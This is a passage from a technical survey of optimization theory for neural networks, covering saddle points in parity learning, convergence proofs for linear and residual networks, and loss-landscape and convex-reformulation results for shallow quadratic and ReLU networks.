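To lower the loss from the saddle, the output must change in a way that correlates with the alternating part. Each of the n/2 leaves reads two bits. If a leaf keeps its original map, the output does not depend on those bits, and the alternating signs cancel when averaged over them. Likewise, if the root does not change, the output does not depend on y, and the signs cancel when averaged over y. All the leaves and the root must therefore change together, and the correlation is a sum of products of at least n/2 + 1 small changes. At a distance r from the saddle, the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1).

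In the terminology of Furman and colleagues, the saddle therefore has order at least n/2, where a strict saddle has order 1. The descent path from their theorem involves all n − 1 nodes here, so the order is also at most n − 2. They conjecture that it is exactly n − 2, and numerical checks for 4 and 8 bits agree. In the scalar chain, the order is the number of layers minus one, and the escape time from a fixed small distance grew exponentially with the number of layers. If the escape time for parity scales the same way, it is exponential in the number of bits.

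Furman and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent comes close to this saddle from typical starting points, or that the saddle makes parities hard to learn. Kearns's theorem is about an unknown subset of the bits, while the saddle calculation is for one known target. The hardness result holds whether or not the saddle explains it. For tree tensor networks, every minimum-norm local minimum is global for every realisable target, but training by gradient descent is infeasible for some of those targets.

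## How is convergence of gradient descent proved for linear networks?

The speed of gradient descent on a linear network depends on the starting point and the layer widths, so a proof of fast convergence must assume something about them. Most such proofs start from the fact that the loss satisfies the PL inequality as a function of the product matrix A. They then show that the weight matrices stay well conditioned, so the loss also satisfies a PL inequality as a function of the weights throughout training.

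### From the product matrix to the weights

Let R(A) be the average loss, R* its lowest value and G its gradient at A. The PL inequality in A requires

½‖G‖² ≥ κ(R(A) − R*)

for some constant κ > 0. For squared error (with the usual factor 1/2), κ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the training inputs. It is large when the inputs cover all their directions evenly. Many theorems assume whitened inputs, for which this average is the identity matrix and κ = 1. Cross-entropy does not satisfy the inequality for all A, because its gradient stays bounded while the loss can grow without limit. These convergence proofs therefore cover fewer losses than Laurent and von Brecht's theorem on local minima.

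The gradient with respect to layer k is BₖᵀGAₖ₋₁ᵀ, where Aₖ₋₁ is the product of the earlier matrices and Bₖ is the product of the later ones. If ‖BₖᵀGAₖ₋₁ᵀ‖² ≥ s‖G‖² for some layer k, then the training loss satisfies the PL inequality at those weights with constant κs. At a saddle, all the layer gradients vanish although G does not, so s must be zero. The proof therefore needs a positive lower bound on s that holds throughout training.

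### One hidden layer

Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, do this for networks with one hidden layer. Let uᵢ be the vector of weights into hidden neuron i, and vᵢ the vector of weights out of it. A network with m hidden neurons computes x ↦ Ax, where

A = (1/m) Σᵢ vᵢuᵢᵀ.

Dividing by m keeps the output comparable across widths, and speeding up time by the same factor compensates for the smaller gradients. Gradient flow then moves each neuron according to

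duᵢ/dt = −Gᵀvᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = −Guᵢ.

By the product rule, the product matrix moves according to

dA/dt = −(GP + QG), where P = (1/m) Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ and Q = (1/m) Σᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ.

The matrices P and Q, the hidden covariance blocks, describe how the incoming and outgoing weights spread over the possible directions. The loss does not depend on them directly, but they control how fast it falls:

dR/dt = −tr(GPGᵀ) − tr(GᵀQG).

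If every eigenvalue of P is at least p and every eigenvalue of Q is at least q, the right side is at most −(p + q)‖G‖², and the PL inequality gives

d(R − R*)/dt ≤ −2κ(p + q)(R − R*).

The remaining step is to find lower bounds p and q that hold throughout training, which come from conserved quantities. For any two neurons i and j, the flow changes uᵢ·uⱼ and vᵢ·vⱼ at the same rate, −(vᵢᵀGuⱼ + vⱼᵀGuᵢ), so their difference uᵢ·uⱼ − vᵢ·vⱼ stays constant. In the example with two weights a and b, this means that a² − b² stays constant.

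To turn this into bounds on P and Q, stack the weights of each neuron into one vector wᵢ = (uᵢ, vᵢ) and let S = (1/m) Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ. The diagonal blocks of S are P and Q, and A is one of its off-diagonal blocks. Let J be the diagonal matrix with an entry 1 for each input and −1 for each output. All neurons obey the same linear equation, so a single matrix Z(t) takes every wᵢ(0) to wᵢ(t). The conservation law implies ZJZᵀ = J, and therefore, for any number a,

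S(t) − aJ = Z(S(0) − aJ)Zᵀ.

If S(0) − aJ has no negative eigenvalue, neither does S(t) − aJ. The upper diagonal block of S(t) − aJ is P − aI, so every eigenvalue of P stays at or above a. In the same way, S + aJ gives a bound for Q. Let a₊ be the largest a ≥ 0 for which S(0) − aJ has no negative eigenvalue, a₋ the corresponding number for S(0) + aJ, and g = a₊ + a₋. Then p = a₊ and q = a₋ are valid bounds at all times, and

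R(A(t)) − R* ≤ exp(−2κgt) (R(A(0)) − R*).

The constant κ depends only on the loss and the data, while g depends only on the starting weights. If A starts at zero, g is the smallest eigenvalue of P plus the smallest eigenvalue of Q. Correlation between incoming and outgoing weights lowers g. For example, with one input, one output, P = Q = 1 and A = r, g is 2√(1 − r²). Every positive definite S(0) gives a positive g, but g can also be positive when all the outgoing weights start at zero, if the incoming weights span the input space. When S(0) = σ²I, both bounds equal σ², so g = 2σ² and the loss gap shrinks at a rate of at least 4σ²κ.

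The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and satisfies the PL inequality in A, but does not assume that it is convex. It also needs g to be positive, which requires at least as many hidden neurons as inputs or outputs, whichever is fewer, so the theorem does not cover networks with a bottleneck.

### A numerical case

Take one input, one output and the loss (A − 1)²/2, so that κ = 1. Two neurons are enough for S(0) = σ²I. One has incoming weight √2σ and outgoing weight 0, and the other has the reverse. The flow keeps P = Q and PQ − A² = σ⁴, which leaves a single equation:

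dA/dt = 2√(σ⁴ + A²)(1 − A).

The loss falls to 1% of its initial value when A reaches 0.9. The theorem guarantees that this happens by time log(100)/(4σ²), and solving the equation gives the actual time.

| σ² | Guaranteed time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 115 | 3.7 |
| 0.0001 | 11,500 | 6.1 |

The guaranteed rate is exact at the start, but training speeds up as the weights grow. A bound that holds for every target cannot include this speedup, because the weights hardly grow when the target is close to zero, and the rate then stays near 4σ². The actual time also increases without limit as σ² shrinks, although only logarithmically. Zhang and Peyré show that A takes at least time ½ log(1 + 1/(2σ²)) to reach 1/2.

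For a single neuron with weights a and b, g equals |a² − b²|. The theorem then gives the same rate as for the two-weight network, and it gives no guarantee when a² = b², since g is zero. Adding a second neuron whose weights are not proportional to those of the first makes g positive even when P = Q.

When g is zero, training may not change the weights at all. Zhang and Peyré give an example with two inputs, two outputs and the target matrix diag(0, 1). At the start, P = Q = diag(1, 0) and A = 0, so every neuron's weights from the second input and to the second output are zero. The gradient G = −diag(0, 1) is nonzero only in the entry for that input and output, so Guᵢ and Gᵀvᵢ are zero for every neuron. The weights therefore never change, and the loss stays at 1/2, although its minimum is 0.

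### Finite width and finite steps

The derivation holds at any width, but when the starting weights are random, g depends on the neurons drawn. For Gaussian weights of variance σ², Zhang and Peyré prove that g is at least (1 − ε)2σ² with high probability once the width exceeds a constant times (d₀ + d₂)/ε², where d₀ is the number of inputs and d₂ the number of outputs. Starting the outgoing weights at zero and doubling the variance of the incoming ones gives the same rate with a width proportional to d₀ alone. If there are fewer outputs than inputs, starting the incoming weights at zero and doubling the variance of the outgoing ones instead makes the width proportional to d₂.

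With one output, D inputs and at most D/16 neurons, the original Gaussian initialization almost always gives g = 0. The theorem then guarantees nothing, even though a linear network with one output has no bad local minima at any width. Training may still converge.

Finite steps break the conservation law slightly. Zhang and Peyré bound the accumulated error and prove that each step of size τ multiplies the loss gap by at most 1 − κτg/√2, provided τ is below an explicit threshold. The threshold is very conservative. In the numerical case with σ² = 1, it is about 0.0005, which guarantees a hundredfold reduction of the loss in about 6,000 steps, whereas direct calculation with τ = 0.1 gives the same reduction in nine. Some limit is necessary, because with τ = 1 gradient descent overshoots on the first step and lands exactly on the saddle at zero on the second.

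### The extra condition for residual networks

A residual network adds each layer's input to its output. In the linear version that Zhang and Peyré study, layer s multiplies its input by I + Aₛ/h, where h is the number of layers and Aₛ is the product matrix of a network with one hidden layer. The conservation law holds in each layer separately, so each layer keeps its own g. But the gradient for a layer is multiplied by the matrices of all the other layers, and their product can become almost singular.

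The theorem therefore assumes in addition that no Aₛ ever has a norm above some constant B < h. Every other layer then shrinks the gradient by a factor of at least 1 − B/h, and the loss gap decays at the rate

2κḡ(1 − B/h)^(2(h−1)),

where ḡ is the average of g over the layers. For fixed B, the last factor tends to exp(−2B) as the depth grows, so the rate does not vanish in very deep networks.

This bound has to hold throughout training, while g has to be positive only at the start. Zhang and Peyré show that the bound can fail in a network with two or more layers, one input, one output and the target −1. If every layer starts with S = I, then every layer has g = 2 and the network initially multiplies its input by 1. The layers stay identical during training, and their common factor shrinks towards zero without crossing it, so the output tends to zero and the loss to 1/2. The network would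 fit the target exactly if one layer had the factor −1 and the others 1, but the symmetric start prevents this.

### What theorems for deeper networks assume about the start

Bartlett, Helmbold and Long (2018), in *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations*, study deep linear networks whose layers all start as the identity matrix. They assume square layers, whitened inputs and squared error, so training minimises ½‖A − T‖², where A is the product of the layer matrices and T is the target matrix.

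If all the singular values of every layer are at least 1 − a, each layer's gradient has squared norm at least (1 − a)^(2(h−1))‖G‖². In a deep network, this bound is useful only if a is at most about 1/h. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the layers stay this close to the identity if the initial loss is below a certain constant. The loss then decays exponentially, and each layer moves only a small distance in total because the gradients shrink along with the loss. The number of steps needed to reach a loss of ε is polynomial in the depth, the dimension and log(1/ε).

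Gradient descent starting from the identity can also converge to a target T far from the identity, if T is symmetric with positive eigenvalues and the network is deep enough. All the layers then remain equal, and each of their eigenvalues converges to the h-th root of an eigenvalue of T, where h is the number of layers. If a symmetric target has a negative eigenvalue, training from the identity fails because the corresponding eigenvalue of the product of the layers never becomes negative. For example, it fails when the target is minus the 2×2 identity matrix, which is a rotation by 180 degrees, even though a deep network can represent this target as a sequence of small rotations, with every layer close to the identity.

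Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, allow many more starts. Their theorem also assumes whitened inputs and squared error, but it allows layers of different widths, provided no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. It makes two assumptions about the starting weights. One is that the layers are approximately balanced. Exact balance means that

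Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ = WⱼWⱼᵀ

for every pair of neighbouring layers. Gradient flow conserves the difference between the two sides, which is the conservation law for pairs of neurons in matrix form, so balanced layers stay balanced.

In a balanced network, all layers have the same nonzero singular values, which are the h-th roots of those of A. If there are no more outputs than inputs, the first layer's gradient B₁ᵀG therefore satisfies

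‖B₁ᵀG‖² ≥ σ^(2(h−1)/h)‖G‖²,

where σ is the smallest singular value of A. The last layer gives the same bound if there are more outputs than inputs. It is then enough to keep A well conditioned, without tracking each layer.

The other assumption does this. For some c > 0, the starting product must satisfy

‖A(0) − T‖ ≤ σ_min(T) − c,

where σ_min(T) is the smallest singular value of the target. Since the loss never rises, A never gets further from T, and its own smallest singular value stays at or above c. Under exact balance and gradient flow, the loss gap then decays at a rate of at least 2c^(2(h−1)/h). For gradient descent with approximate balance, Arora and colleagues prove a similar rate per unit of training time, with a largest allowed step size that shrinks in proportion to 1/h³ as the depth grows, apart from factors that depend on c and T. They also give examples in which training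 fails when either assumption does not hold.

With identity layers, the margin condition holds whenever ‖I − T‖ < 1/2. With small random weights and a single output, it holds about half the time, when A starts on the same side of zero as the target. With two or more inputs and outputs, it never holds when A starts very close to zero, because ‖T‖ is at least √2 times σ_min(T) in those dimensions.

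Exact balance makes all the conserved numbers uᵢ·uⱼ − vᵢ·vⱼ zero, which implies g = 0. The theorem of Zhang and Peyré therefore gives no information about balanced networks. Their lower bound comes from the initial imbalance, whereas Arora and colleagues use balance to relate the layers to A and then need the margin to keep A away from low rank.

Large width can replace both assumptions. *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Du and Hu, 2019) proves that gradient descent from a Gaussian start converges to a global minimum of the squared error at an exponential rate if the hidden width grows in proportion to the input dimension and the depth. Networks this wide avoid the exponential dependence on depth that Shamir proved for chains of single neurons.

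A rough calculation explains why the width has to grow with depth under Gaussian initialization. A suitably scaled Gaussian layer of width m changes the length of a vector by a random factor that typically differs from one by about 1/√m. Over h layers, the relative error grows to about √(h/m), which stays small only if m is much larger than h. Orthogonal matrices avoid this error because they preserve lengths exactly. Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020) show in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* that the width must grow linearly with depth for Gaussian initialization but need not depend on depth for orthogonal initialization.

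The convergence result with the weakest assumptions gives no convergence rate. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (Bah, Rauhut and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradient flow converges to a critical point from any initialization, but that point need not be a global minimum.

### Four layers from a small random start

None of these theorems covers the most obvious case, a deep network of moderate width with small random weights. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization*, prove convergence in polynomial time for one version of it. The network has exactly four layers, all of them d × d matrices, and starts from independent Gaussian weights with a sufficiently small scale. All singular values of the target must be equal, so the target is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix (or of a unitary matrix, if the weights are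 complex). The training loss also includes the penalty

(a/4) Σⱼ ‖WⱼWⱼᵀ − Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁‖²,

with a large coefficient a, which pushes neighbouring layers towards balance. For complex weights, the transposes become conjugate transposes.

The proof divides training into three stages. First, the penalty balances the layers. Second, the smallest singular values grow until they are comparable to those of the target. Third, the loss falls exponentially. To show that the weights stay away from saddles during the second stage, Luo and colleagues track a nondecreasing lower bound on the smallest singular value. Their argument is harder to extend to an odd number of layers, so the theorem covers four layers rather than three.

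Training succeeds with high probability when the weights are complex, but the theorem guarantees success only about half the time when they are real. Under gradient flow with exactly balanced layers, a singular value σ of the product changes at a speed proportional to σ^(2−2/h), so it cannot reach zero in finite time. The determinant of a real product therefore keeps its initial sign, which is opposite to the target's with probability 1/2. A complex determinant can change sign by moving around zero. Luo and colleagues prove that the loss does not converge to zero when a real product starts with the wrong sign, but their proof covers only this balanced flow.

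### Weight decay and stochastic gradients

The theorems so far use the gradient of the loss on all training examples, and most have no penalty on the size of the weights. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Laus, Parkinson and colleagues, 2025) adds weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The network learns to recover signals from fewer linear measurements than the signals have coordinates. The signals lie in an unknown low-dimensional subspace, and the measurements must approximately preserve the length of every vector in it.

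The start is a standard Gaussian one, in which the variance of each weight is one divided by the number of inputs to its layer. The hidden width must exceed a constant times

d · sr(X) · poly(h, c_X),

where d is the dimension of the signals. The other quantities describe the matrix X of training signals. Its stable rank sr(X) is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them, and its condition number c_X is the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero singular value.

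In the first phase of training, the singular values of the relevant matrices stay close to their initial values, and each step multiplies the reconstruction error by at most 1 − 1/(32c_X²). This continues until the error reaches a level set by the strength of the weight decay. In the second phase, the error may rise slightly while weight decay shrinks the part of A that acts on directions outside the measured subspace. Without weight decay, this part remains and amplifies noise in new measurements. Laus and colleagues prove these properties for a specified number of steps, so their theorem guarantees an accurate and robust solution but not convergence to the exact minimum of the penalised loss. The theorem is also of little use when X has very small nonzero singular values, because they make c_X very large.

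In practice, training usually estimates the gradient from a random subset of the examples at each step. Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, prove a result for this method with the loss

L(w) + λ(½‖w‖²)^β,

where λ > 0 and β is at least the number of layers h. If β equals h, λ must also exceed a threshold that depends on the data. The step sizes must stay below an explicit limit and shrink slowly enough for their sum to be infinite, but fast enough for the sum of their squares to be finite. The inputs need not be whitened.

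Under these conditions, with probability one, the penalised loss converges, and both its gradient and the distance from the weights to the set of critical points tend to zero. The theorem does not guarantee that the limit is a global minimum, and for some starting weights it is not. With two or more layers, the weights never change if they all start at zero. This point is a saddle, and the penalty does not turn it into a minimum, because for small weights of size t the penalty grows only like t^(2β), while the loss can fall like tʰ.

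The penalty is meant to keep the weights bounded. The gradient of a deep linear network's squared error is not globally Lipschitz, so the standard theorems on stochastic gradient descent apply only if the weights stay in a bounded region. Nguegnang and colleagues prove that the weights stay bounded for the penalised loss, but the question is still open for the plain squared error.

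## Which shallow nonlinear networks of finite width keep the guarantee?

The theorems on linear networks rely on the loss being convex in the product of the weight matrices. With quadratic activations, the loss is again convex in a matrix built from the weights, and wide enough networks can be free of bad local minima. For most other activations, including ReLU, large width guarantees only that, from any weights, some path leads to a global minimum without the loss rising.

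The networks below have d inputs, one hidden layer of m neurons and, unless stated otherwise, one output. Neuron j has incoming weights uⱼ and outgoing weight vⱼ, so the network computes Σⱼ vⱼσ(uⱼ·x), where σ is the activation. There are n training examples.

### Quadratic activations

If σ(z) = z², the network's output is xᵀMx, where

M = Σⱼ vⱼuⱼuⱼᵀ.

The output is linear in M, so any convex loss is convex in M. In *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks*, Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee (2017) fix the outgoing weights and train only the incoming ones. They prove that, for any training examples, the squared error has no bad local minima and only strict saddles if at least d outgoing weights are positive and at least d are negative. This condition requires at least 2d hidden neurons.

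A symmetric d × d matrix has at most d positive and at most d negative eigenvalues, so networks that satisfy the sign condition can represent every such matrix. Their function set is therefore convex.

The proof resembles the earlier argument for a product of two matrices. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to M. At a critical point, Guⱼ = 0 for every neuron with a nonzero outgoing weight. If the incoming weights of the positive neurons span all d dimensions, then G = 0. Otherwise these vectors are linearly dependent, because there are at least d of them. Some numbers aⱼ, not all zero, then satisfy Σ aⱼvⱼuⱼ = 0, where the sum runs over the positive neurons. Changing each of these uⱼ by taⱼb, for any vector b and small number t, changes M by exactly

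t²(Σ vⱼaⱼ²)bbᵀ.

The sum in brackets is positive, so at a second-order critical point bᵀGb cannot be negative for any b. The same argument for the negative neurons shows that bᵀGb cannot be positive. So G = 0, and because the loss is convex, M is a global minimum. These steps work for any convex loss with continuous second derivatives, not just squared error.

The global minimum need not be zero, but Soltanolkotabi and colleagues show that it is zero for almost all inputs if n is at least d and at most a constant times d². For squared error, G is proportional to the sum of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, each weighted by the error on example i. If these matrices are linearly independent, which is possible for up to d(d + 1)/2 examples, then G = 0 implies that every error is zero.

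### Fewer neurons and weight decay

Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, set all outgoing weights to 1 and add the weight decay penalty (λ/2)Σ‖uⱼ‖². They prove that d hidden neurons are then enough for the guarantee, for any training examples and any convex loss with continuous second derivatives. The network can represent only matrices M without negative eigenvalues, but this set is still convex. The penalty equals λ/2 times the sum of M's diagonal entries, so the penalised loss is also convex in M.

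Let H be the gradient of the penalised loss with respect to M. At a second-order critical point, Huⱼ = 0 for all j. If the uⱼ are linearly dependent, the argument above also shows that H has no negative eigenvalues. For any other matrix M′ in the function set, convexity then gives

F(M′) ≥ F(M) + ⟨H, M′ − M⟩ = F(M) + ⟨H, M′⟩ ≥ F(M),

where F is the penalised loss and the angle brackets again mean the sum of the products of corresponding entries. If the uⱼ are linearly independent, there must be exactly d of them, so they span the whole space and H = 0.

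With fewer than d neurons, the proof still works if the uⱼ are linearly dependent at every critical point. Du and Lee ensure this by adding a small random term Σ uⱼᵀCuⱼ to the loss, where C is a random matrix without negative eigenvalues. If m(m + 1)/2 > n, then with probability one the perturbed loss has no bad local minima and all its saddles are strict. If m independent vectors uⱼ satisfied Huⱼ = 0, H would have a kernel of dimension at least m, which imposes m(m + 1)/2 conditions on its entries. The n examples give only n free numbers for satisfying these conditions, so the uⱼ can be independent only for exceptional choices of C.

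For 1,000 examples, this requires 45 hidden neurons, regardless of the number of inputs. The theorem applies only to the perturbed loss, but when C is small, a global minimum of that loss is nearly optimal for the original loss.

These theorems hold only if the outgoing weights are fixed. Suppose a network with one input trains both layers on a single example with input 1 and target 1. If every uⱼ is 0 and every vⱼ is −1, nearby weights can produce only outputs of zero or less, so these weights are a local minimum, however many neurons the network has. The minimum is bad because setting u₁ = v₁ = 1 and the other neurons' weights to zero fits the example exactly.

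Soltanolkotabi and colleagues trained both layers in their experiments, with targets generated by a network whose outgoing weights were all 1. Bad local minima of this kind therefore existed at every width, and the experiments measured how often gradient descent succeeded despite them. With 20 inputs and 100 examples, the estimated chance that it reached a global minimum from all ten random starts passed one half between five and six hidden neurons. That is far fewer than 2d = 40, and roughly where the incoming weights begin to outnumber the examples.

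### Local minima with an inactive neuron

When all outgoing weights are 1, mixing the neurons' weight vectors uⱼ with a rotation matrix leaves M and the penalty unchanged. If the uⱼ are linearly dependent, some rotation sets one of them to zero. Du and Lee's proof therefore depends on the network having, in effect, a spare neuron.

Benjamin Haeffele and René Vidal found a similar condition for models that are sums of identical factorised parts. Sun and colleagues describe the version for networks with one hidden layer and a positively homogeneous activation, which satisfies σ(cz) = cσ(z) for c > 0, as ReLU does. In such a network, a local minimum is global if at least one hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero.

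A short argument shows why, for a loss R that is convex and differentiable in the outputs. Write s(u) for the list of activations that a neuron with incoming weights u produces on the training inputs. Let f be the network's list of outputs, g the gradient of R at f, and

Q = (λ/2)Σ(‖uⱼ‖² + vⱼ²)

the weight decay penalty, where λ may be zero. Giving the inactive neuron the small weights tu and tv changes the penalised loss by t² times

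v g·s(u) + (λ/2)(‖u‖² + v²),

plus smaller terms. At a local minimum, this expression cannot be negative for any u and v. For the neurons already in the network it must be zero, because otherwise scaling the neuron slightly up or down would lower the loss. Adding up over neurons gives g·f + Q = 0, and g·f′ + Q′ ≥ 0 for any other network with outputs f′ and penalty Q′. By convexity,

R(f′) + Q′ ≥ R(f) + g·(f′ − f) + Q′ ≥ R(f) + Q.

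The local minimum is therefore at least as good as any network of any width.

A neuron does not meet the condition just by outputting zero on all the examples. The single ReLU in Berner and colleagues' bad local minimum had zero outgoing weight but nonzero incoming weights, so small changes to its weights could not make it activate on the example where it was inactive.

### As many hidden neurons as training examples

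With at least n hidden neurons, convexity of the loss in the last layer's weights is often enough for the guarantee. The hidden activations form a matrix Z with one row for each of the n examples and one column per neuron. If Z has rank n, the outgoing weights can produce every list of n outputs. The loss is convex in these weights, so a critical point with such a Z is a global minimum. Sun and colleagues give a condition on the derivatives of the activation at zero under which an arbitrarily small change to any weights can give Z rank n. ReLU does not have this property, since small changes to neurons that are inactive on every example leave their columns of Z at zero.

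A full-rank Z near every point still does not exclude bad local minima, because a local minimum may lie exactly where Z loses rank. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with one neuron, one example and the loss

(1 − vσ(u))², where σ(z) = −(z − 1)²/8.

At u = v = 1, the output is 0 and the loss is 1. As long as v is positive, the output cannot rise above 0, so this point is a local minimum. But the loss is 0 at u = 2, v = −8.

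Moving u slightly away from 1 raises the loss a little and gives Z full rank. Lowering v from there reduces the loss steadily to zero. A purported proof from the 1990s that wide networks with sigmoid activations have no bad local minima relied on such descending paths from nearby points. The example shows that these paths do not rule out a bad local minimum, and later counterexamples showed that the theorem is false.

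Sun and colleagues report that, for one neuron and one example with nonzero input and target, the squared error has no bad local minima if and only if the activation σ has no local minimum or maximum with value zero. Strictly increasing activations and z² + 1 meet this condition, but ReLU and z² do not.

### A path on which the loss never rises

Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, study the absence of spurious valleys, a weaker property than the absence of bad local minima. For any number c, the weights with a loss of at most c may form several connected pieces, and a piece that contains no global minimum is a spurious valley. There are no spurious valleys if and only if a continuous path leads from any weights to a global minimum without the loss rising.

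Venturi and colleagues prove that a network with n or more hidden neurons has no spurious valleys, for any continuous activation, any convex loss and any number of outputs. They construct the path in three stages:

1. If some columns of Z are combinations of others, shift the outgoing weights of those redundant neurons onto the others. This can be done gradually without changing any output on the training examples, and the redundant neurons end with zero outgoing weight.
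2. Move the incoming weights of these neurons until Z has the highest rank that any weights can give it. The outputs do not change, because the neurons' outgoing weights are zero.
3. Move all the outgoing weights in a straight line to their optimal values. The loss is convex along this line and lowest at its end, so it never rises.

In the example with one neuron, the path lowers v from 1 to 0 at a constant loss of 1, then moves u away from 1, and finally lowers v below 0. As with tree tensor networks, such a path can start at a bad local minimum because its first stretch is flat. Gradient descent does not follow that stretch, because the gradient there is zero.

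A loss without spurious valleys has no strict bad local minima, meaning ones where every other nearby point has a higher loss. This excludes very little for ReLU networks without weight decay, because their local minima are generally not strict. As in linear networks, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the loss unchanged.

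### How wide must the hidden layer be?

The number n matters in this proof only as an upper limit on the rank of Z. Venturi and colleagues replace it with the dimension of the space spanned by all the functions x ↦ σ(u·x), which they call the upper intrinsic dimension. For a polynomial activation, this dimension is finite and does not depend on the number of examples, so the theorem also covers the average loss over an infinite population. For σ(z) = z², it is d(d + 1)/2. With squared error and one output, they reduce the width required for this activation to 2d + 1, or 201 neurons instead of 5,050 for 100 inputs. Both layers train in this theorem, so the network can have bad local minima, such as the one with all vⱼ = −1, but no spurious valleys.

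The lower bounds use the lower intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of hidden neurons that can represent every function in the same space. Suppose the activation is never negative and does not grow too fast, and the width is at most half the lower intrinsic dimension for d − 1 inputs. Then the squared error has a spurious valley for some data distribution. For any number K, there is a distribution for which the loss is at least K above the global minimum throughout some open region of weights, and rises by at least K along every path from there to a global minimum. A random start has a positive probability of landing in this region.

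For quadratic activations, bad distributions exist up to a width of d − 1. Widths from d to 2d remain unresolved, though Venturi and colleagues expect d neurons to be enough. For ReLU, sigmoid and other nonpolynomial activations that meet the conditions, the lower intrinsic dimension is infinite when the input has at least two dimensions, so bad distributions exist at every width. This does not contradict the theorem for n hidden neurons, because the distribution is chosen after the width and must contain more distinct inputs than the network has hidden neurons.

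These are worst cases. Venturi and colleagues show that, for positively homogeneous activations and randomly chosen incoming weights and biases, there is usually a path along which the loss never rises and ends within ε of the best possible expected squared error, if the width is at least of order (1/ε) log(1/ε). Spurious valleys can still exist, but from a typical start they can trap training only at low loss. The path again changes only the last layer. Venturi and colleagues note that training only this layer usually works less well than training both, and that descent may not converge to a global minimum even without spurious valleys.

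### Rewriting ReLU training as a convex programme

For ReLU networks with weight decay, a global minimum can be found by solving a different problem that is convex. Pilanci and Ergen (2020) derive this convex problem using duality in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, but it can also be built directly from the network.

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs xᵢ. The activation pattern of a neuron with incoming weights u is the diagonal matrix D with a 1 for each example where u·xᵢ ≥ 0 and a 0 for each of the others. Only finitely many patterns D₁, …, D_P can occur. The weights that share a pattern form a region whose closure is a convex cone. On this cone, the neuron's activations are DXu, which is linear in u.

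Two changes then remove the remaining non-convexity. The first replaces each neuron's weights u and v by the single vector |v|u. Rescaling the neuron so that ‖u‖ = |v| gives the lowest penalty without changing the function, and that penalty is λ‖|v|u‖. The other change merges neurons that have the same pattern and the same sign of v by adding their vectors. The sum stays in the cone and gives the same outputs, and by the triangle inequality its penalty is no higher. This leaves at most two vectors for each pattern, pᵢ for positive outgoing weights and qᵢ for negative ones. Training becomes the problem of minimising

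R(Σᵢ DᵢX(pᵢ − qᵢ)) + λΣᵢ(‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖),

where pᵢ and qᵢ must lie in the cone for pattern i. The objective and the constraints are convex. Each nonzero pᵢ in a solution gives one hidden neuron, with incoming weights pᵢ/√‖pᵢ‖ and outgoing weight √‖pᵢ‖. Each nonzero qᵢ does the same with a negative outgoing weight.

The convex programme and the original problem have the same lowest loss if the network has at least m* hidden neurons, where m* is the smallest number of nonzero vectors in any solution of the convex programme. This number is at most n + 1, and it can be much smaller because the penalty on the norms tends to set many vectors exactly to zero.

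The main cost is the number of patterns. If X has rank r, then

P ≤ 2[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, r−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 100 examples, this allows up to 200 patterns when r = 2, but almost four trillion when r = 10. The programme has 2dP variables. For fixed r, the time needed to solve it is polynomial in n. By comparison, *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (2023) puts the cost of the best known direct method, a brute-force search over patterns, at order 2ᵐn^(dm), which is exponential in the number of neurons. The convex programme avoids this but is exponential in d when X has full rank d. Pilanci and Ergen point out that no method can avoid exponential growth in d unless P = NP, even with two hidden neurons. They also solve a smaller programme with a random sample of the patterns, which often gave a lower loss than ordinary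 training in their experiments but need not give the global minimum.

### What the convex programme reveals about the original loss

Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020), in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, show that with at least m* neurons, the convex programme's solutions give every global minimum of the original loss, up to reordering neurons and splitting or merging parallel ones. They also describe all the points where training can stop. These are Clarke stationary points, which generalise critical points to functions with kinks, such as the loss of a ReLU network. Each is a global minimum of a smaller convex programme that contains only the patterns of the network's current neurons. A bad local minimum can therefore be improved only by using patterns that those neurons lack.

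Wang and colleagues also prove that there are no spurious valleys when the width is at least n + 1 + m*. If a network's neurons are scaled so that ‖u‖ = |v|, the number of active neurons can be reduced to n + 1 along a path of constant loss. The m* spare neurons can then be given the weights of an optimal network. Multiplying the old neurons' weights by √(1 − t) and the optimal ones by √t mixes the outputs and the penalties in the proportions 1 − t and t. The loss is convex in t and lowest at t = 1, so it never rises as t goes from 0 to 1.

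Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024), in *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality*, show that only finitely many directions are possible for the incoming weights at stationary points when the loss is strictly convex in the outputs. At a global minimum, the reason is the inequality from the argument about inactive neurons. With ‖u‖ = |v|, it becomes

|g·s(u)| ≤ λ‖u‖,

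which is the constraint in Pilanci and Ergen's dual problem. Every neuron in use must attain equality. Within one pattern, g·s(u) is linear in u, so at most one direction can attain equality for each sign of v. Other stationary points solve smaller programmes of the same kind, and there are only finitely many of those.

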